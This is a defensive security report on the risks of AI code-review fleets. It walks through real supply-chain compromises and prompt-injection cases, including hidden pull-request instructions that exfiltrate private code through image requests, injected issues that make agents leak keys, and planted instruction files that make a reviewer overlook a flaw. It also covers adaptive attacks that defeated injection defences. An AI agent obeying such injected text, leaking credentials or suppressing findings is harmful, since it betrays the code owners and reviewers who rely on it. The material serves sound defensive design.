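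These accounts come from companies that benefit from showing what their tools can do, and all of the systems relied on people. An operator approves every phase change in OpenHack, and a Quarkslab researcher guided the search and checked its findings. AVDH works from rules that Mandiant's consultants wrote from experience. A skilled group could probably come close to Mandiant's result, but none of this shows that a novice could. However, an attacker doesn't need 100 flaws, only one working flaw that the defender has failed to find and close.

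Someone who compromises a fleet may get much of the information in the system inventories and architecture documents that Mandiant gives AVDH, since recon agents like Cloudflare's write such documents themselves. An intruder who takes only the code doesn't get these documents.

### What attackers can find without the source

Determined attackers have long found flaws without source code, and governments publish some of their code. A stolen copy of a codebase might therefore add little to what a capable attacker can already do.

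That is largely true of software that outsiders can get hold of. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed one group using Gemini, Google's model, to research flaws in the built-in software of TP-Link devices, which anyone can buy and take apart. It also found criminals planning to attack many organisations at once through a popular administration tool. The tool is open source, so they didn't have to steal its code. They had a zero-day, a flaw that attackers know about before the software's maker has a fix. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped them find and exploit it, partly because their script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score.

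An attacker gains nothing by stealing code that is already public. Stealing the findings saves the cost of a search, but at the British teams' £32 a finding, that saving is small. The attacker mostly gains time, because the list shows which flaws the owner knows about and has not yet fixed.

When a private program runs only on an organisation's servers, as many of Alberta's applications probably do, an outsider has no copy to take apart and can only send requests and watch the responses. Cloudflare reports that against a well-defended target, even a frontier model has to probe and adapt, and is often easier to detect than a careful human. An attacker with the source code can do most of the search for vulnerabilities without sending any requests that the organisation could detect.

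Reading code is also the best way to find certain flaws. The criminals' zero-day let them bypass the second step of a login because a developer had written a mistaken assumption of trust into the code. Google says models are good at spotting such contradictions between what a developer intended and what the code does. Conventional tools look for crashes and dangerous functions, so they tend to miss these contradictions.

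Having the source code still doesn't guarantee that an attacker can get in. They can use a flaw only if their input can reach it and the protections around it don't stop them. The zero-day worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. A fleet that reviews a private codebase might give an attacker both the flaw and the credentials needed to use it.

### The CodeRabbit compromise

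CodeRabbit sells a service that uses AI models to review proposed changes to its customers' code. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Kudelski Security got from one submission to a key that covered all of its GitHub customers. Amiet (2025), in *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, describes a chain with five links:

1. Anyone could open a free trial and have CodeRabbit review code they had written.
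2. Besides consulting a model, the service ran conventional analysis tools on the submission. One of them, RuboCop, took its settings from the submitted code, and those settings could make it run other parts of that code.
3. CodeRabbit normally ran its tools in a sandbox, but RuboCop ran outside it on a production server.
4. The tool's environment contained the service's own secrets, including the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub App.
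5. With that key, anyone could act as the App for every customer who had installed it, and read or change the code in the repositories they had selected.

An attacker could have copied private code, altered programs or replaced their official downloads with malware. The key's access tokens expire quickly, but whoever holds the key can keep making new ones. The same environment contained a database password and CodeRabbit's keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so one submission exposed several of the six prizes.

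The attack on CodeRabbit exploited a weakness in the ordinary software around the model, so a model that resisted every malicious instruction would not have prevented it. CodeRabbit's automated review of the hostile submission warned of a critical security risk while the service was running the submitted code.

The figure of a million repositories comes from CodeRabbit's website. Amiet counted more than 80,000 installations on GitHub, many of which probably covered several repositories. He tried the key on only a few of them, to avoid disrupting the service. The million probably also includes repositories on other platforms, which a GitHub key can't open.

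CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) reports that the company switched RuboCop off within an hour, replaced the relevant credentials within three, and moved the tool into its sandbox within twelve. The company then checked its other services, found none outside the sandbox, and added automatic checks that stop anyone deploying a service without one. Its investigation found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data or acted maliciously. But none of the changes it lists reduces what the App's key can access, so its customers still depended on nobody obtaining that key.

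*How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes an attack on Qodo, another AI review service, similar to the one on CodeRabbit. The attack started with a comment on a pull request and gave Amiet's team control of a production server, from which an attacker could have gained write access to customers' repositories. An administrator key for Qodo's Amazon cloud account also leaked twice, and the team obtained it.

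Hostile code can reach a government's own fleet even if strangers can't sign up for a free trial, because the government's repositories may contain outside contributions and copies of other people's software. A harness like Cloudflare's compiles and runs the code it reads. If the workers' environment also held the fleet's main key, hostile code in a single repository could give an attacker access to all the others.

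### The Trivy compromise

Attackers can also reach an organisation by tampering with its scanner before the organisation receives it, which is called a supply-chain attack. The largest recent example involved Trivy, Aqua Security's free vulnerability scanner, which many teams run in their build pipelines.

Snyk, another security company, traces the attack to an unsafe workflow in Trivy's repository. A third company's tool had flagged the workflow in November 2025, but on 28 February 2026 an attacker exploited that workflow to steal an access token that worked throughout Aqua's GitHub organisation. At least 33 workflows used the token. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) acknowledges that when the Trivy team replaced its credentials in March, it missed some that the attacker still held.

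On 19 March, the attacker published an infected version of Trivy and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on trivy-action, the component that runs the scanner in GitHub pipelines. Any pipeline that used one of those labels fetched the malicious code on its next run, even though its owner had changed nothing. The Trivy team contained the attack in about three hours, but Aqua tells users to treat trivy-action as suspect for almost twelve hours. Three days later, the attacker got back in, published more infected copies and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua found no sign that the attack had reached its commercial products.

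Microsoft (2026) traced what the malware did on the machines that ran it. The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, sent them to the attacker, deleted its temporary files and then started the real scan. The pipeline finished with the expected results, so its operators had no reason to suspect anything. The campaign then spread to KICS, a scanner from Checkmarx, and to LiteLLM, a gateway that connects programs to models from different providers. By late April it had also reached a command-line tool from the password manager Bitwarden.

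The European Commission was among the victims. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, has high confidence that the attacker obtained one of the Commission's Amazon cloud keys through Trivy. The Commission was using an infected version, and the attacker had the key on the day the infected versions appeared. Within hours, the attacker was using TruffleHog to look for more secrets. The Commission's security team received its first alerts five days later.

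By then the attacker had already taken data from websites that the Commission hosted for up to 71 clients, at least 29 of them other EU bodies. An extortion group called ShinyHunters published about 92 GB of compressed data from these sites, including names, email addresses and some messages. The key could also have given access to more of the Commission's cloud accounts, but investigators found no indication that the attacker had entered them.

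There were many other victims. Hartman (2026) names the AI company Mercor as the first to confirm a breach and reports that Mandiant counted more than 1,000 compromised cloud software environments. The networking company Cisco may have lost more than 300 private repositories, according to a BleepingComputer story that SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) summarises. This is less certain because the story relies on an unnamed source, as SC Media's *Trivy supply chain intrusion reportedly compromises Cisco source code* notes. If the story is right, the thieves used stolen credentials to get source code, which they could then search for new flaws.

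A fleet faces this risk because its harness also includes ordinary software. Alberta's agents started from the output of a rules engine, and Cloudflare gave its hunters Semgrep. An organisation that uses several models may well connect to them through a gateway such as LiteLLM. An infected update to any of these would run on the fleet's machines and could steal any secrets there, even if every repository the fleet scanned was harmless.

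### Attackers, entry points and blast radius

The blast radius of a component or credential is the set of repositories and systems that an attacker can reach by compromising it. In the table below, the rows on infected updates and submitted code draw on the Trivy and CodeRabbit cases. The other rows are inferences from how fleets work.

| Attacker | Entry point | Prize | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
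| Extortion group | Infected update to a scanner or model gateway | Credentials on the fleet's machines | Every system those credentials open |
| Extortion group or foreign intelligence service | Stolen access token for the fleet | Source code and any keys in it | Every repository the token can read, and every system the keys open |
| Foreign intelligence service | Findings store | Unfixed flaws, some with working exploits | Every system that runs the flawed code |
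| Outsider who submits code | Tool that runs the code where it can read secrets | The review service's master key | Every repository the service can open, including other customers' |
| Insider with a backdoor to hide | Text in a repository that the agents read | A flaw that the fleet fails to report | The program with the backdoor and anything that depends on it |
| Supply-chain attacker | Agent that drafts fixes | A harmful change inside a patch | Everyone who installs the patched program |
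| Reseller of model access | Stolen key for the model provider | Free use of the model | The operator's account with the provider, up to its spending limit |

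## Attacks hidden in the code under review

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers in the 1970s. Norm Hardy describes it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which he calls a nearly true story. Users could name a file where a compiler would write debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to any file there. One user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory, and the compiler overwrote it with the debugging output.

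The user had no right to touch the billing file, but the compiler used its own permission to carry out the user's request. The file name arrived in one known place, where a programmer could add a check. A code review fleet has no such place, since any comment, file name or document its agents read might act as a request. Someone who can write to one repository may therefore be able to use the fleet's permission to read all of them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says this kind of misuse takes longer to detect, because the agent acts under its own trusted identity and the logs look legitimate.

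### Who can write to the code

Anyone with a GitHub account can propose a change to a public repository or open an issue to report a bug. A fleet that reads only accepted code is less exposed to these outsiders, because a maintainer has approved each change. But maintainers check whether a change works and is safe to run, and few will consider how a language model might interpret a comment in the code.

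Employees and contractors write directly to internal repositories. Outside developers in effect do too, because most programs rely on outside libraries, called dependencies, and teams often copy a library's files into their own repository. The organisation hasn't vetted these developers and may not know who they are.

An intruder with a stolen account can write whatever its owner could. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its own GitHub repositories after hackers planted malware. One group of researchers said the malware would steal people's credentials when they opened it in AI coding tools such as Claude Code or Google's Gemini CLI. Most of the other cases below are demonstrations by security researchers, so they show what is possible but not how often criminals do it.

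An attacker who can plant something in a repository may want to leak data, run code on the fleet's machines, or make the fleet overlook a flaw. Leaking data requires a way to send it out, and running code requires a tool that executes it. Hiding a flaw requires only influencing what an agent writes in its report.

### Text that steers the model

Copilot Chat, GitHub's assistant for questions about code, had a flaw in 2025 that closely matches Hardy's story. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how one of the firm's researchers put instructions in the description of a pull request, inside a comment that GitHub doesn't display. When another user asked Copilot Chat to explain the pull request, the model followed those instructions. Copilot Chat works with the permissions of the person asking, so it could open that user's private repositories, which the researcher could not.

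The researcher still had to get the data out. The easiest way would have been to load images directly from an outside site, but GitHub blocks this and shows outside images through its own relay. The researcher prepared an invisible image for each letter and symbol, and had the model spell out the stolen text as a series of these images. The order of the image requests revealed the text. In the demonstration, the stolen text described an unfixed vulnerability in a private project, which is the kind of information a findings store holds. The researcher also got the model to search the user's entire codebase for Amazon cloud keys.

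GitHub disabled images in Copilot Chat, which fixed the flaw by 14 August 2025. The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) lists press coverage from 8 October. The fix blocked one way of leaking data, but Legit Security doesn't mention any change in how the model treats hidden text.

Agents in build pipelines have a similar weakness, and many of them run automatically. *PromptPwnd*, Daelman's December 2025 report for the security firm Aikido, describes an agent that sorted incoming issues in Google's Gemini CLI repository. The pipeline inserted each issue's title and text into the agent's prompt. The agent had access to a model key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests.

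Aikido tested the attack on a private copy of the repository with test credentials. It submitted an issue telling the agent to write the keys into the issue's text, and the agent did so. On the real repository, anyone could have read the keys. The agent could use only four harmless-looking commands, one for printing text and three for viewing, editing and commenting on issues, but these were enough to leak the keys. Google had also applied the usual protection against command injection, which keeps a stranger's text in a variable so that the machine doesn't execute it, but this didn't prevent the attack because the model still read the text.

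Google fixed the problem within four days of Aikido's report. Aikido says the same pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, but the company sells a product that looks for this pattern.

Some products limit who can start the agent. By default, the pipeline versions of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run only for people who can already write to the repository. Operators can switch off this restriction, and Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* reports that any outsider can get around some non-default settings and start the agent. Such limits do little to protect a fleet that scans every repository on a schedule, because it will eventually read the attacker's text whether or not the attacker has write access.

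The closest case to an attack on a fleet is Comment and Control, whose targets included Claude Code Security Review, an agent that automatically checks code for vulnerabilities. A specially written pull request title led the agent to run commands, collect credentials and publish them as a security finding. Aonan Guan developed the attack with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, and SecurityWeek described it in April 2026 in *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

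The stolen data therefore left through the reviewer's normal output, which a network filter would normally allow. A fleet's findings usually go to a private database, so an outsider wouldn't see them. But a developer who receives the findings for their own repository might be able to plant text in it that makes the reviewer include another team's secrets in the report.

All three companies confirmed the problem. Anthropic rated it critical and blocked one command the attack had used. Google added warnings to the agent's standing instructions. GitHub called it a known architectural limitation. Guan says the attack on Anthropic's tool still works in principle with different text, though he hasn't attempted a full bypass since the fix. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of the companies published a security advisory,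 so people running older versions had no warning.

Hostile text can also come from outside the repository. The security firm Tenet warns that agents trust whatever their MCP connectors return, which can let an attacker run code on a developer's machine (reported in Asokan, 2026, *Canadian Province Deploys Claude To Scan 400 Million+ Lines Of Code*). Someone at Cloudflare who can file a ticket might, without changing any code, influence the agent that judges whether bugs matter in production.

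### Files that tools obey

Some attacks work without persuading the model. A harness that compiles a repository runs whatever commands its build scripts contain. Conventional tools may also take their settings from the code they check, as RuboCop did at CodeRabbit, and coding agents have added their own settings files.

Claude Code reads a settings file from the repository so that everyone on a team gets the same setup. Anyone who can commit to the repository can change this file. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security firm Check Point describe three flaws they found in this arrangement. One involved hooks, commands that run automatically at certain points, such as the start of a session. Claude Code normally asks before it runs a command, but once a user had answered yes to a general question about trusting the folder, it ran the hooks without asking again.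 Anthropic fixed this in August 2025 with a clearer warning.

The second flaw let the settings file approve MCP connectors in advance, so their start-up commands ran before the user had time to read the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed it in September. The third let an attacker redirect Claude Code's model requests to their own server, which received the user's API key before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic fixed it in December. Check Point published all three flaws on 25 February 2026.

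A stolen API key gave an attacker free use of the model and access to colleagues' files. Anthropic's customers can store files in a workspace that several keys share. The service doesn't let anyone download a colleague's upload, but Donenfeld and Vanunu asked the model to make a copy and downloaded that. If a fleet kept source code in such a workspace, one hostile settings file could have exposed all of it.

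All three fixes rely on a person to read a warning and decide, but a fleet working through thousands of repositories overnight has nobody to do this. Its operator must either accept every repository's settings in advance or make the harness ignore them, and ignoring them is much safer. Alberta's agents used Claude Code, so its engineers would have faced the same choice.

### Instruction files

Coding agents also look for instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md, in which a team explains how to build and test its program. These files contain ordinary prose, but the software around the model presents it to the model as instructions from the operator. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an attacker writes one of these files.

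Researchers tried eleven attacks on five pipelines, with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They ran each attack five times, using a fresh GitHub repository and a real pipeline for each run. In some attacks, the hostile text was in an issue or the description of a pull request. In others, an outsider's pull request added an instruction file, and the agent reviewing it loaded that file as trusted guidance before anyone had accepted the pull request.

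In 10 of 14 comparisons using the same model, pipeline and text, the attack worked through the file but not through the description. One attack, which aimed to steal the key for Google's model, failed every time through the description and succeeded in all five runs through the file. Two of the attacks on Claude Code also worked through the file in every run on the code-hosting services GitLab and Hugging Face.

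Once the harness has loaded the file, the model can't detect that a stranger wrote it. Human reviewers may miss the problem too. The Rules File Backdoor, an earlier attack cited by Isbarov and colleagues, used invisible characters to hide instructions from them.

Removing all such text files before the review stopped six of the nine attacks that arrived by pull request, but the agent then failed one of five ordinary review tasks. A fleet could probably avoid some of that loss in performance by letting its agents read the files as documentation without loading them as instructions. The hostile text would then reach the agents by the less trusted route, where the attacks failed more often.

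### Making the fleet overlook a flaw

In one of the GitInject attacks, a pull request added code to protect web forms against forged requests. When comparing secret values, the code took slightly longer to reject some wrong guesses than others, which can help an attacker work out the secret. A comment above it wrongly described the timing as constant. The pull request also added an instruction file with directions not to flag such comparisons because a separate security team reviewed them. Claude reported only unrelated problems and described the comparison as properly handled. When the researchers left out the instruction file, Claude flagged the flaw despite the misleading comment.

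Limiting the agent's tools does not stop attacks that manipulate its judgement, because the agent doesn't have to do anything unusual for them to succeed. Isbarov and colleagues found that restricting tools reduced the number of successful attacks from nine to five. Four of those five manipulated the agent's judgement, and the fifth ran up the bill for the model. Allowing the agent only to advise stopped it from merging code on its own, but its advice was still wrong.

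Suppression is also harder to detect than a leak. The researchers could check for a leaked key by inspecting the repository after the run. To check for a missed flaw, they needed a second model to judge the review, and they then read each verdict they reported. They also knew where the flaw was, whereas a fleet's operator doesn't and so can't tell a repository with a suppressed finding from one with nothing to find.

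Text that suppresses a finding may be hard to distinguish from a normal project note. For example, a note saying that another team reviews the cryptography would be true in some organisations. Mandiant's explorer agent reads the documentation and marks directories to skip, so a false statement there could cause later agents to miss a backdoor, unless the consultant who approves the threat model notices. Cloudflare's recon agents write one architecture document for all the hunters, so if it repeats a false claim that a function never receives outside input, every hunter starts with that claim.

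Using multiple reviewers makes it harder to hide a flaw, because the attacker needs every agent that examines the flaw to miss it, whereas leaking data requires only one agent to obey. If hostile text has a 50% chance of fooling each of five independent reviewers, the chance that it fools all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The chance is higher when the agents share a model or an architecture document, because they tend to fail together. The benefit disappears if a single validator can reject a finding, because the attacker then has to fool only that validator.

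### How often models follow injected text

Isbarov and colleagues cite two earlier tests. In one, agents running on GPT-4 complied with 24% of indirect injections. In the other, hostile rules files got Copilot and the code editor Cursor to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Isbarov and colleagues' own results vary widely between models. The table counts the attacks that worked by each route, leaving out one that only wasted money.

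| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

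Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in this table, so the choice of model matters. The strongest model from each company did at least as well here as the company's other models, whereas an older benchmark found that more capable models were easier to steer.

An attack that failed in all five runs could still have a success rate as high as 43%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The researchers also tested only particular attacks, and others might succeed. On the other hand, they reported the problems to the companies, which may have fixed some of them since.

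Tests that only simulate an agent's tools can be even more misleading. Isbarov and colleagues ran 69 possible attacks on real pipelines and through three widely used simulators. On the real pipelines, 14 worked. The best simulator, AgentDojo, classed 10 of those 14 as failures, and the other two classed all 14 that way. One reason is that GitHub's standard step for copying code onto a build machine leaves an access token in a settings file. An agent that prints the file leaks the token, but the simulated machines have no such file. Changing one line of the pipeline's configuration stops the step from leaving the token, and this didn't affect the agent's ordinary work in the researchers' tests.

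An attack with a low success rate is still a risk, because an attacker can try many times. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1% per attempt, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same chance.

A fleet gives an attacker many chances to succeed with the same file. If fifty hunters read a hostile file and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. The next full scan gives the attacker another fifty attempts. If the file is in a library that many teams have copied, scans of every repository that contains the library add more.

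But these attempts may not be independent. In the GitHub tests, all five runs of each attack gave the same result, which suggests that an attacker gains less from repeating the same text against the same model than this calculation implies. A sensible attacker would therefore vary the wording. The fleet also adds some variety, because each hunter reads the file for a different task.

### Defences inside the model

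Developers have tried to make models resist injection with extra instructions, special training and separate detectors. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, most against prompt injection and the rest against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through. But their tests generally used a fixed list of known attacks or generic automated ones, whereas a real attacker can study a defence and adjust.

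Nasr and colleagues adjusted their attacks to the defences they tested. For most of these, they used a program that proposed hostile text, scored the result and improved the text over many rounds. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people. The table shows how often the automated attacks beat some of the defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
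|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector checks for hostile text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Another separate detector | 71% |
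| MELON | Runs the model again with a harmless task and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The first two defences had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. On a selected set of cases, the program succeeded in 69%, while the people in the competition collectively succeeded in all of them. The researchers include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would all benefit from a working defence, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result.

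These percentages probably overstate the risk from one stranger's comment in one repository. The attackers had plenty of computing power and could see the result of each attempt, including the confidence score when they attacked a detector. Someone who hides text in a government repository may never learn whether an agent read it. But they can practise first, because many fleets use commercial models and Cloudflare has published the design of its harness. An insider who sees the fleet's reports gets feedback directly.

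In 2026, Google answered Comment and Control by adding instructions to the agent's prompt, the same general approach as the prompting defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken six months earlier. The agent kept the same tools, so an attack reworded to get past the instructions could do the same damage. The results for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are more encouraging, but they come from a small set of named attacks. Nasr and colleagues warn that defences with near-perfect scores on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

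A designer can reasonably expect a good recent model to ignore most injected instructions, and should choose the model partly on that basis. Detectors are also worth having because they stop careless attackers with little effort. But across thousands of repositories and repeated scans, the designer should assume that some worker will eventually follow an injected instruction. The safest rule is to assume that anyone who can write to a repository controls every worker that has read it, and to give those workers only the permissions, tools and network access that would be acceptable in that case. For the same reason, a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the repository is free of flaws someone with write access wanted to hide.

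## Limiting what each agent can open

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The principle is that every program and user should work with only the privileges needed to complete the job. Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also limits the damage when someone takes control of a program.

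How much least privilege protects depends on how broadly the job is defined. If the job is to scan a government's code, the fleet needs to read all of it, so one token for 3,400 repositories is consistent with the principle. A worker looking for command injection in one service needs little beyond that service's code. An operator who expects some worker to eventually obey hostile text should therefore apply the principle to each task.

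It is hard to limit what many kinds of agent can open. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. Code review is easier than most cases because the harness assigns each worker a repository and can limit its access to that repository, even though nobody knows which files the worker will open.

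The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete, with privileges set separately for each sub-task.

### The credential broker

A credential broker is a service that holds the long-lived key and issues short-lived, narrow tokens for single tasks. With a GitHub App, the process could work like this:

1. An administrator creates an App that can read code and do nothing else, installs it on the repositories to be scanned, and moves its private key into a key service.
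2. The scheduler, the part of the harness that hands out tasks, sends the broker the name of one repository.
3. The broker checks that this repository is due for a scan and that the scheduler isn't making an unusual number of requests.
4. The broker writes a short statement identifying the App, and the key service signs it. The broker sends this to GitHub with the repository's name and a request for read-only access, and GitHub returns a token.
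5. A fetcher, which is a small program outside the sandbox, uses the token to download the code. It makes a snapshot, a plain copy of the files at one moment, and discards the token.
6. The harness puts the snapshot into a fresh sandbox and starts a worker there. The worker receives files and never a credential.
7. When the task ends, the harness collects the result and destroys the workspace.

A key service is a hardware device or cloud service that signs messages with a key but never reveals it. GitHub calls the private key an App's most valuable secret and suggests keeping it in such a service. Wilcox (2026), whose team does this, says most people overlook the advice because many tutorials show them how to download the key and store it in an environment variable. Kudelski's researchers found CodeRabbit's key in a tool's environment. The free library described in PyPI's *HashiCorp Vault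 for GitHub Apps* supports the safer method. It imports the key into a vault once, has the vault sign each request, and exchanges the result for a GitHub token.

An attacker who can't copy the key may still use it. Anyone with permission to request signatures can obtain tokens for every repository the App covers, for as long as that permission lasts. In Microsoft's setup guide for an Azure agent that helps run cloud services, the App's key stays in a vault, but the agent's own identity can sign with it. In a code review fleet, only the broker should have permission to sign. Project Navi, a company that responded to NIST's paper, proposes a similar division for agents that write software, with the untrusted agent, the broker and a privileged runner in separate containers.

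If a token request doesn't list any repositories, GitHub returns a token for every repository the App can reach, and if it doesn't list permissions, the token has all of the App's permissions. A bug that dropped either list would therefore produce an overly broad token without causing an error. GitHub's reply includes the token's permissions and, where applicable, its repositories, so the broker can check them and reject any token broader than the one it requested.

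On self-hosted versions of GitHub, a request that covers too many repositories and permissions can fail. Among other remedies, GitHub suggests installing the App on every repository in the organisation, but this would widen the fleet's access. Requesting one repository at a time should avoid the error.

The fetcher needs careful design because it handles both a token and potentially hostile files. It should copy the files without running them, and it shouldn't automatically follow submodules, which are links that pull in other repositories. It should leave out Git's settings file, which may contain an access token, and include the repository's history only if the task needs it. If a company keeps all its code in one repository, a token for that repository would cover everything, so the fetcher would have to give each worker only certain directories.

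Snapshots also keep tokens from expiring in the middle of a scan. GitHub's tokens expire after an hour, but Cloudflare's scans usually take three to four hours, and the longest took just over 14. A worker that used a token throughout would need a way to keep requesting new ones, and hostile text could steer the worker into misusing that access. With a snapshot, the token only has to last for the download, and the broker can cancel it afterwards. Operators should test that cancellation works, because in April 2026 GitHub began moving these tokens to a stateless format. Servers can usually check stateless tokens without looking anything up, which can make them harder to cancel early.

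### When agents request new tasks

Agents create many of a fleet's tasks. Cloudflare's hunters create siblings, and its tracers start new searches in other repositories. If a worker could queue a task for any repository, hostile text could cause it to start a second worker in a sensitive one, even though neither worker has a credential. The first worker wouldn't see that repository's files, but it would write the second worker's instructions and could direct that worker to copy source code into its findings.

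The broker can prevent most of this with fixed rules. A sibling has to stay in the same repository as its parent, and a tracing task can open another repository only if that repository uses the flawed library. The harness can also make agents fill in a form with fields for the function and type of attack, so they can't pass on instructions in free text.

Asking a person to approve every request would probably work badly. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* (August 2026) warns that people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. Reviewing the 25,472 entries on Cloudflare's wishlist at one minute each would take about 425 hours. It makes more sense for code to decide routine requests and for people to decide unusual ones, such as access to a production configuration file.

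### Token lifetime and scope

Suppose a thief steals a token that covers *S* repositories and expires in *T* seconds. If the thief can copy *r* repositories a second, they can take at most *S* or *r* × *T* repositories, whichever is smaller.

At one repository a second, copying Alberta's 3,400 repositories takes about 57 minutes, so a thief with an hour-long token for all of them could copy everything. At 35 characters a line, the current files come to about 16 GB, which an ordinary connection of around 38 megabits a second could download in that time. The full history would add more, but the thief could also run several downloads at once.

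The table assumes one copy a second and the earlier rough figure of 2% for repositories with a live credential.

| Token | Lifetime | Repositories exposed | Expected number with a live credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole estate | 1 hour | 3,400 | 68 |
| Whole estate | 5 minutes | 300 | 6 |
| 500 repositories, the most GitHub lets a request list | 1 hour | 500 | 10 |
| One worker's hourly queue | 1 hour | 3 or 4 | 0.07 |
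| One repository | 1 hour | 1 | 0.02 |

A short token lifetime protects little unless the token's scope is also narrow. To limit a thief to four repositories through expiry alone, the token would have to expire after four seconds. A thief who still controlled the machine could also take the next token.

The hourly queue in the table comes from Alberta's pace of 3.4 repositories per agent per hour. Issuing a separate token for every repository would mean 170 tokens an hour across the fleet, or about one every 21 seconds. A broker could easily handle that, so there is little reason to let one token open even an hour's queue of repositories.

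A token's lifetime matters more when someone finds the token later, for example in a log or an old snapshot. A long-lived key may still work after several years, whereas a token that expires in an hour would be useless by the next day.

These figures assume that the thief gets only one token. If all 50 workers kept hourly tokens on the same machine, someone who took it over would gain access to about 170 repositories. Hostile text in a library that 200 teams have copied could also steer 200 workers, each with access to a different repository.

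### Workload identity and token exchange

The broker has to verify that a request comes from the scheduler. Workload identity makes this possible by having the platform that runs a program confirm that program's identity. The scheduler then doesn't need a password in its settings, which would be another long-lived secret for someone to steal.

Booth and colleagues describe one way to do this. The SPIFFE framework defines cryptographic identities for running programs, and the SPIRE software issues them. SPIRE checks facts about a program, such as which machine it is on and which account started it, then gives it a short-lived identity document. The broker accepts requests only from the program with the scheduler's identity.

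The next step is token exchange, standardized in RFC 8693 (2020). A program gives a token service one token and receives another, which can have a narrower scope. The new token can also record who is acting and on whose behalf, so a log could show that the fetcher opened a repository for a particular task.

Wilcox wrote in March 2026 that GitHub Apps don't support exchanging a workload identity directly for a GitHub token. The broker therefore has to accept workload identities from the fleet and use the App's key with GitHub. A direct exchange would be better because the scheduler could get a token without anyone having to keep a private key.

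GitHub's installation tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who holds one can use it. NIST points to a protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires a program to prove with each request that it has a matching private key. A stolen token is then useless without the key. An operator could use this protocol between the parts of its own harness but couldn't make GitHub adopt it.

Transaction tokens may also suit a harness. They carry details of the original request from one service to the next, so each service can check them. The Internet Engineering Task Force draft *Txn-Tokens* (2024) gives five minutes as an example lifetime for a token. In a fleet, a token could name the task and its repository, and each service could refuse requests about anything else.

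NIST is still working out how to apply these standards to agents. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published in October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, agents should have their own identities and minimal, temporary, revocable access. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. A broker does this by making access decisions in ordinary code.

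NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide with example designs, but in November NCCoE was still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) An operator building a fleet now can use established parts but will have to test the combination itself.

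### Tracing a flaw across repositories

Limiting each worker to one repository conflicts with tracing, which follows a flaw in a library into the programs that use it. Cloudflare says the connections between programs contain more bugs than one might expect, but it gives no figure.

The simplest solution is to give a tracer all the code, so that it can follow any lead, including one that nobody anticipated. But hostile text in any of 3,400 repositories could then steer it, and it could leak the contents of all the others. Booth and colleagues also list as an open question how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined.

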